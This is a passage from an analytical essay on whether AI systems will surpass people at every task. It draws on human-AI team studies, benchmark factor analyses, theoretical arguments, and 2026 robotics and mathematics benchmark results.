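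Whether machines dominate also depends on whether we compare a person with one machine or several. Kelly asks whether one system will beat people at everything, but an employer can use a different system for each task. If we add to the invented table a bargaining program that scores 9 at negotiation and 1 at the other two skills, neither it nor the newer system dominates the person. But their best combined scores are 9, 8 and 9, against the person's 6, 5 and 8. A collection of specialised machines threatens jobs as much as a single general one, so the trade-offs Kelly describes don't protect workers. The trade-offs may matter more for control, because separate systems would have to act together.

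The human side of the comparison can also be a group rather than one person. Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard (2025), says that superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies and religions. A machine that could outperform any individual would still have to outperform organisations of thousands of people, and those organisations can use machines too.

### Teams of people and machines

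Narayanan builds his optimism on this last possibility. He argues that people's performance at most tasks depends much more on their learning and tools than on their biology. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, though modern brains are no better than ancient ones. AI is one more tool, so better AI also lets people do more. The race that matters is then between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. He calls the goal "co-superintelligence".

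Before his talk, Weston and Foerster (2025) had used the word in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* for the result of people and AI systems doing AI research together. The two Meta researchers want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but they also expect AI to surpass people by a large margin "in all task metrics" in the long run. They see working together mainly as a way to reach that point faster and more safely, with people able to steer at each step. Narayanan accepts that people may become unable to stay ahead in some distant future, but he thinks it is far too early to give up.

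His comparison with the ancient visitor supports only part of his case, because it shows that a person with a tool beats a person without one. To win the race, a person with a tool must beat the tool alone. Garfinkel and colleagues also joke about this, saying that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a human together. This is trivially true of size, because a sailor adds his weight to the ship's. Performance doesn't add up that way, because a bad partner can make the result worse.

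Chess provides the longest record. After Kasparov lost to IBM's computer in 1997, IBM refused him a rematch. In 1998, according to Case's *How To Become A Centaur*, he played the first game of "centaur chess", in which a human player works with a computer. In a series of open tournaments between 2005 and 2008, such teams did better than the best players and the best programs on their own. Kasparov concluded that method mattered most, and that a weak player with a machine and a good way of using it could beat a strong computer. According to Coey, the best teams beat the best engines from 2005 until around 2014.

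For some years, chess programs that could already beat any person still played better when teamed with people. Team members reported that they had worked out which things they did better than their program and which it did better. Winning at chess is one task, but it draws on several skills, and people were presumably still better at some of them. A machine's lead at every task would therefore not show that people had become useless. The human contribution lasted until about 17 years after Kasparov's defeat, so a similar period could matter to someone's career but would be too short for a society to rely on.

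Chess is a single game with very dedicated players, but researchers have also run experiments on ordinary tasks, measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes augmentation, in which the team beats the person alone, from synergy, in which the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which allow comparison between tests with different scales.

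| | Team compared with the person alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 analysis | +0.53 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but teams of a person and an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A team that always knew whose answer to use would do at least as well as its better member, so real teams must often choose the wrong answer.

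One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI on two tasks, with opposite results. On telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the team 90%. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Across the whole analysis, teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

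This counts against the idea of winning the race by teamwork, since the gains appear where people are already ahead and turn into losses where machines are ahead. But the result has limits. Many participants were students or online workers paid by the task, so the experiments provide little evidence about the best specialists. The better of two scores is also a slightly too high standard, because the higher of two noisy measurements tends to include some luck. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 analysis include the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues leave out the experiments with unusual results, the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for that analysis, and the human checks on their work were small.

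How the partners divide the work may matter more than the average result. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 set, the AI and the person each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance. Those experiments showed a slightly positive effect (+0.22), but there were too few results to rule out chance. In the larger body of evidence available by 2026, teams with some division of labour did better than teams without it. The researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments, because the teams that divided their work may have differed in other ways.

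In the 2024 analysis, teams did better by 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing and drawing, though this too could have been chance. But Fortune (2025) reports a later experiment on beauty product advertisements, run by business professors at New York University and Emory University, in which those made entirely by AI did best. They raised the click rate by 19% in an online trial. Advertisements that people had made and AI had then edited were less effective.

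The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes tests that would measure the human contribution directly. It writes a team's performance as f(K, L), where K is computing and L is minutes of human time. The AI alone scores f(K, 0), the person alone scores f(0, L), and the slope ∂f/∂L is what one more minute of human time adds. A machine dominates people if f(K, 0) is at least as high as f(0, L) on every task and higher on some. Dominance doesn't determine the slope, so a person who is worse than the machine at everything is still worth including as long as her time improves the joint result by more than it costs. Going by Coey's dates, human time stopped improving the joint result in chess around 2014.

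## Whether machine skills rise together

A period in which machines lead on some skills and people on others could last for generations if machines improve at one skill at a time, but it might be brief if their skills all rise together. Researchers have looked for evidence by checking whether AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, also do well on the rest.

### From many tests to one factor

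Two tests correlate when systems that score well on one tend to score well on the other. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling straight line. The scores below are invented and have no upper limit.

| Test | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
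|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Coding | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Picture puzzles | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Every pair of these tests has a correlation of 1, so you can work out all three of a system's scores from any one of them, and a single number per system can replace all three. That number is the system's position on a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests, and in this case all of it.

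Real scores are less tidy, and analysts often use principal component analysis to find out how close they come. The method rescales the tests so that they count equally, then looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible. This sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as it can of what is left, and so on. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the variation is

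(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With three tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 80%. With no correlation it is still a third, because each test contributes equally. For forty uncorrelated tests it would be 2.5%, so a share of 60% is much more impressive with forty tests than with four.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for people in 1904, after noticing that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about why the scores are correlated. One mental capacity might affect all the scores, or different tests might draw on some of the same smaller processes.

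### The evidence from AI benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, a measure that uses only the order of the models. If scores followed a bell curve, two benchmarks with this correlation would agree about which of two models is better roughly 77% of the time. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's description of its method gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the 0.79 and 0.68, apparently by mistake.

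A coding test predicts how models rank on a maths test nearly as well as another maths test does. But part of this agreement comes from differences in the models' ages. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, since the newer one is better at nearly everything. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may disagree more.

These correlations encouraged Epoch to build its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one number per model. The index assumes that a model with capability C will, on a benchmark with difficulty D, get a score of about

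σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low number despite being very good in its own field.

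Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation, while the second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. The second gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

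Other samples also point to one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. This method, a relative of principal component analysis, separates what tests share from what is specific to each. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and chose to describe their scores with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They found that larger models do better overall, but that as models grow, gains on one benchmark can come with worse results on another. They also point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the entries provide much less independent evidence than the same number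 of unrelated models would.

### A possible decline since 2024

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. The data include only 246 of the 546 possible scores. Nineteen models have results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and graduate science. For those 19, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

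Leaving out the science test raises the number of models to 22, which Krakauer divides by release date.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many steps before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all relied on larger models and more data, and then began to specialise.

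The fall from 92% to 64% comes from comparing eight models with four, which is very little evidence. Krakauer checked his results by shuffling the scores within each test 10,000 times to see how large a component chance alone would produce. He couldn't do this for the last period because four models are too few. In every group he could check, the first component was larger than chance would explain and the second was not. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share on the four tests never dropped below 90%.

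His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on all five tests between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. He argues that age cannot explain the fall because the models within each period are so close in age. However, the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so the earlier group may have had a wider range of quality, which tends to raise correlations. The best models were also nearing the top of some tests, and a test does little to distinguish models that all score near the maximum.

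Krakauer gets the same 77% for all 19 models after removing the average improvement over time from each test. This suggests that general progress inflates the raw 90%, but the factor is still strong at 77%.

He also claims that the models' skills trade off against each other. After he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten pairs of tests have negative correlations, and the average is −0.24. But the arithmetic guarantees some of this. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must sum to almost zero. If one remainder is positive, others have to be negative, and with five tests the average correlation comes out near −0.25 whether or not improving one skill weakens another. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlates with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding, so there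 may be smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor.

### Skills that never appear in the data

The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival way of evaluating AI, objects to the whole approach because a factor can only account for differences between the models in the sample. If every model has an ability, or every model lacks it, their scores don't differ and no factor will represent it. If someone added a test of carrying a sleeping child upstairs, every chatbot would score zero, the analyst would have to drop the test, and the general factor would look as strong as before.

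The results also depend on the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, whereas AI researchers tend to use whatever benchmarks are popular, many of them about maths and reasoning. One study found three factors, another found one and Epoch found two. The ADeLe Team attributes these conflicting results to changing models and narrow tests.

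Their own method defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a question requires, so a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models were tested. They tried it on 15 models, by now fairly old, using questions from kinds of task that were new to the prediction method. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. This is useful for predicting performance, but it cannot show that the 18 abilities are the right ones.

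The team also finds it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. Both can be true if the unevenness is relative to people. Models could all share one profile of strengths and weaknesses, differing mainly in overall level, and that profile could be very different from a human one.

### Adding people to the comparison

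Suppose a person takes the three invented tests and scores 50 on law, 50 on coding and 60 on picture puzzles. System 4 beats her by 40 points on law and 30 on coding but trails by 20 on puzzles. Neither is better at everything, even though a single general factor explains all the variation among the systems' scores. This is possible because correlations don't depend on the level of the scores. Halving every system's puzzle score would leave all the correlations at 1 but double the person's lead over System 4 on puzzles to 40 points.

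Let G be a system's position on the general factor, from 1 for System 1 to 4 for System 4. The systems then score 10 + 20G on law, 20G on coding and 10G on puzzles. More generally, if machines score cᵢ + λᵢG on test i and the person scores hᵢ, a machine matches her on every test once

G ≥ the largest of (hᵢ − cᵢ)/λᵢ

where each λᵢ is positive. In the example, machines catch up with her at G = 2 on law, at 2.5 on coding and only at 6 on puzzles. A system at 6 would score 130 on law and 120 on coding, far above her 50, before it drew level on the last test. So even a perfect general factor allows a long mixed period. Its length depends on how unevenly human abilities are spread along the machines' scale, and comparing machines with each other can't reveal that.

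Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence that human and machine skill profiles differ. They gave adapted neuropsychological tests to ten models and small groups of people, and checked whether the same versions were hard for both. The difficulty rankings for pairs of people had a median correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about as close to people as people were to each other. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so they did relatively better where people struggled.

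One test involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. People scored 0.90 on average from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several did very badly on the harder picture version. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Only 11 people took this test, so the results are at most a first indication.

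Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people can be ranked on one scale because human brains are fairly alike, and language models on another because they resemble each other, but the two scales agree poorly. Lewis adds that the machines' mix of skills looks jagged only when human skills are the standard. A bat might find the human mix just as jagged, because people see well but echolocate badly.

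Epoch's index at first had no value that corresponded to human ability or to general AI, as a commenter noted under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then put groups of people on the same scale, but cautioned that a model at "expert" level had matched experts only on closed-ended benchmark questions.

A single scale also fit people and models together poorly. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract picture puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single capability score cannot account for both patterns. The first version avoided the problem by leaving out the tests that people find easy, and a successor from the end of August 2026 used four scales instead of one.

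The best models scored above every human group on one of the four scales, scientific knowledge and reasoning, though that scale largely rewards broad recall. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On long practical tasks, models were roughly level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they probably did better than the average person but worse than experts. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models, so it doesn't show whether those models outperform people.

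These placements are uncertain because the analysts had only 6% of the possible scores. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still scoring lower than average people on puzzles. The human scores for long practical tasks are also based on only a handful of measurements.

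### What a point on the scale is worth

Epoch says that a 10-point gain on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis disputes this. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is 3 units above one that scores 27%, but that distance depends on the S-curve Epoch chose. Lewis notes that a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fits the data about as well. It would give different distances between the models but rank them in nearly the same order.

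The tests have also changed. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 cover maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis finds that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. He suggests that this could partly explain why progress on the index seemed to speed up in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Lizka (2026) had already warned in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* against reading speed-ups into scores that have no natural units.

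We can still tell whether machines dominate people, since dominance depends only on which ranks higher on each skill. In the invented example, stretching or squeezing the scale for G would change how far apart the overtakings appear to be, but machines would still overtake the person on law first, coding second and puzzles last. Extending a line on the index to predict when machines will overtake people at everything relies on the scale's spacing, which Lewis doubts.

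### Why the scores move together

The prediction also depends on what causes the correlations. Epoch describes two possibilities, which could produce the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want many of them and developers pay to improve each one.

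Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although training on one kind of task may still help with others. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on.

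The difference matters most for the tasks that people still do better. In a deep world, machines would keep improving even at tasks that nobody tests or trains them for, so people's lead in those tasks would shrink. In a contingent world, that lead could last until someone found it worth paying to train machines to close it. Machines might then never surpass people at every task, yet still overtake them at nearly everything employers pay for, because developers have the most reason to invest in those skills.

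## Whether machines can lead on every task

The second case in the either-or argument requires machines that are better than people at every task. If nobody could ever build such machines, people would always lead at something, and only the first case would matter.

### The argument from physics

A translator's brain is a physical system that takes in light and sound, changes state according to the laws of physics, and moves her hands to write a translated lease. Every other task that people perform is also done by a physical system. Unless living tissue can do something that no artificial material can, engineers could in principle build another system that does these tasks.

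Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes this argument more precise. It uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of instructions and never runs out of memory. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical process can compute. Fox reasons that quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, describes every physical system, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer. If so, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could predict how a brain would respond to any input.

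Nobody has proved the thesis, and Fox treats it as a belief that physics supports. Even if it is false because brains use a process no computer can simulate, that would hardly guarantee humans a permanent lead, since the process would still be physical and engineers could try to build a machine that used it too. Fox also considers influences from outside physics, and quotes Hofstadter and Dennett's reply that if we found one moving physical things, we would decide we had discovered a new kind of physical event.

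This only gets machines to the human level. They might go further, because we know of nothing that makes that level a maximum. Human brains are limited by the size of skull that can fit through the birth canal and by the energy a person can get from food. A data centre has neither limit, and its owners can add processors or run a thousand copies of the same program. Machines passed the human level at chess and arithmetic long ago. People can already do some tasks perfectly, such as playing noughts and crosses. A machine can only match them on quality at those tasks, though it may still be faster or more reliable.

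### Possible, affordable and soon

A machine that physics allows may still need so much computation that no one could afford to run it. An ordinary computer may need exponentially more steps to simulate a quantum system than the system itself goes through. If every extra particle doubled the number of steps, simulating 300 particles would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A machine that matched a human translator would presumably not have to copy her brain in such detail, just as a chess engine doesn't copy a grandmaster's neurons. Engineers would have to work out how much computation this would save.

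A machine that outperforms people at a task is possible if the laws of physics allow it, affordable if running it costs no more than the work is worth, and coming soon if engineers will build it within the period someone is planning for. People who disagree about AI and jobs often have different conditions in mind. For example, someone can accept that physics allows a machine to outperform plumbers and still expect plumbers' jobs to be safe for twenty years.

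### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects even the possibility of what he calls superintelligence, an entity next to which people would look like children or ants. In an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, he argues that we can define such a thing but nobody can build it. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready, which compare methods of solving problems. Roughly, if v(A, f) is how well method A does on problem f, then for any two methods A and B

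Σ v(A, f) = Σ v(B, f)

where both sums run over every possible problem f. A method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

A guessing game shows why. The player sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and guesses a third. There are eight possible sequences. Each pair of digits can be followed by either 0 or 1, so every fixed rule for guessing is right on exactly four of the eight. Suppose a person guesses 1 after two 1s and 0 otherwise, while a machine always repeats the second digit. Suppose also that in their world the third digit always matches the second, so only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur.

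| | Right on the four sequences that occur | Right on the four that never occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The totals are equal, as the theorem requires. But of the four sequences that occur, the machine matches the person on three and beats her on the other, 011. It does worse only on sequences that don't occur. Real tasks resemble the four that do, because the world is very regular. For example, leases follow grammar and dropped cups fall. A machine could therefore beat people at every task that anyone wants done without violating the theorem.

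Hoel knows that the theorems cover problems that never arise, and relies on a looser principle instead. He imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. No such organism exists. He thinks adapting to one environment probably always makes an organism less fit for others, and he expects the same of minds.

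Trade-offs between skills are real, but a gain in one skill requires a loss in another only when a design is already as good as it can be. A reader replied to Hoel that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that people may themselves be far from the limit. The same reader pointed out that the speed of light limits how fast a machine can go but still allows machines that are very fast by human standards. A machine also has an easier task than Hoel's organism, because it only has to beat people rather than every specialist in nature.

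Hoel's claim, like Kelly's, is about single systems. He says that no single brain or network will play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and also factor enormous numbers. Neither claim rules out a collection of specialised machines that together do what no single one can. Leading AI models already have different strengths. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Epoch AI's capabilities index by subject. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A firm that needs both kinds of work can pay for both models.

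This reply is weaker when one task needs several skills at once. A nurse who lifts a frightened patient has to judge his weight, keep her balance and talk to him, and each of these affects the others. Hoel remarks that large integrated systems are hard to make, and his argument is strongest for tasks like this. In a note later added to the essay, he partly revises his view. He still calls true superintelligence impossible, but he accepts that single agents now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see general AI equal to people in his lifetime.

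### Whether people gain a lead for each one they lose

Among the tasks that people want done, nothing ensures that people are ahead at one whenever machines get ahead at another. Grandmasters didn't become better at anything else when chess programs overtook them. In the guessing game, the leads do balance if we count all eight sequences, since the machine's extra success on 011 matches the person's on 010. But 010 never occurs, so nobody would pay her to be good at it.

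Autor and Thompson's figures on employment since 1940 show that new kinds of work appear. But a new task is new to both people and machines, so people lead at it only if they learn it better.

Past predictions about what machines will never do have a poor record. Fox cites prominent computer scientists who wrongly claimed that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Fox now trusts only two such claims, that machines will never break the laws of physics and never compute what a Turing machine cannot. But events can only refute a claim that something will never happen, not confirm it, so every settled case is a failure. The record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the limits of machines, but a much weaker reason to think that any particular human lead is about to end.

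### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Another objection is that many tasks depend on tacit knowledge, such as how hard to press the knife when spreading peanut butter. Autor and Thompson answer that AI can acquire such knowledge, and work in robotics now supports this.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a test that robots beat within months. He had assumed that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. When he visited the company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both by vision alone. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model trains on the recordings. The robot can then do the task without anyone having to put the skill into words.

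The method depends on having recordings. Suppose a plant manager can hear when a certain pump is about to fail, and has heard it fail three times in thirty years. Nobody recorded the sound, and nobody is going to break the pump hundreds of times to get more examples. Engineers do have ways to produce many examples from a few demonstrations. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes one in which software varies the movements of a human demonstration inside a simulator and discards the versions that fail. Simulation helps because a physical robot can gather at most 24 hours of experience a day. Ai2, a research institute, reports robotics models that trained entirely in simulation and then worked on real robots without any further data collected by hand. But a simulator helps with the pump only if somebody already understands the pump well enough to simulate it.

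A machine that learns by copying people also tends to end up about as good as they are. To do better it needs something more, such as practice against a score, which is how programs became so strong at Go. Practice works well when a computer can tell within seconds who won, but badly for work like diplomacy, where it may take ten years to learn whether a concession was wise and no one ever learns what would have happened otherwise. Tacit knowledge no longer looks like a barrier in principle, but people will probably keep their lead longest where examples are rare and results are slow or hard to judge.

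### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many things people find easy are very hard for machines. Computers could do algebra decades before a robot could clear a table. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we can cross a cluttered kitchen without noticing how hard that is, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand years.

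The paradox is a weak objection to the idea that machines can lead on every task, because hands and eyes are as physical as brains. Ai2 calls intelligence in the physical world "fundamentally harder", but in an announcement of progress on it. The paradox is more useful as a prediction. It suggests that machines will catch up with mathematicians before they catch up with movers and cleaners, which is roughly what has happened.

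### Robots at the end of 2026

At the end of November 2026, machines still led on some tasks and people on others, with people's clearest lead in physical work. The number of robots in factories is a poor measure of machines' physical ability because the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a remote human operator, as Epoch AI notes. Several new tests instead have general AI models control a robot.

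The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published one of them, AA-Robotics-Sim, on 25 November. A model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. With partial credit, it scored 71 out of 100.

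Scores varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they always pressed it between the robot's palms because they couldn't grasp it properly. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once despite a warning in the instructions.

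Another test, Robots' Last Exam, consists of whole tasks, such as preparing a drink in a café. Its designers took them from the American government's classification of occupations. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results, which were released on 28 November and also come from a simulation.

| What the models had to do | Best result among nine models |
|---|---|
| Single tasks from a prepared starting position | 46 of 80 |
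| Whole workflows with grippers that float freely | 5 of 16 |
| Whole workflows with a simulated robot body | 0 of 16 |

Much of the drop from the first row to the others probably comes from errors building up. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the work, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* describes LADDER, a test in which the best models succeed about a third of the time when they have to perform eight to ten actions in a row. A robot that succeeded at each action about 88.5% of the time would complete nine in a row about a third of the time, but it would finish a twenty-step job less than 9% of the time. To finish nine steps 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each one about 99.4% of the time. This shows why a robot can look impressive in a short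 video and still be useless in a kitchen, though the calculation is only a rough guide because real errors aren't independent and a robot that notices a mistake can sometimes correct it.

The scores also depend on how much other software helps the model. In its experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained to do so. In the Artificial Analysis test, a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score. Astra did very well on tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled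 with tasks that need precision. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, so a couple more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

Speed is another problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is far too slow for most work. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. But Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on board a robot.

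People's lead is nonetheless shrinking quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, scored 46.1 on the humanoid test, and less than three months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71. Some gains don't need a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI bill of $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell to 4 minutes and the average bill to $12.72. Ten attempts at one task aren't many, and $12.72 is still far too expensive for standing up three bottles. But if better controls can make this much difference, we can't infer much from today's failures about what the same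 models will manage next year.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, humans have nearly lost their lead on hard problems with checkable answers. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A researcher in the right field would need several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the hardest part, which has 43 problems. It originally had 50, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. A model being tested can reason and run code, and it submits a short program that returns the answer.

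Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems on the earlier version, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which would be all but one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by 12 September Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

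OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the earlier version, along with their solutions. This access would be a serious worry if its models did well only on those problems, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Astra's score of 98% means it failed about one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all the problems hidden from OpenAI.

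FrontierMath problems have known answers, unlike the questions research mathematicians work on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered both significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none.

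This score doesn't show that people are better at such problems, because Bloom chose only problems that mathematicians hadn't yet solved. The score may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. One earlier AI proof filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The test is most informative about cost. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more of the problems. Its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, which is cheap for a result that mathematicians care about. But nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Epoch AI tried most of the other problems two to five times without success. Even if a model can solve a problem in one affordable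 run, the search for that solution may be expensive and may fail.

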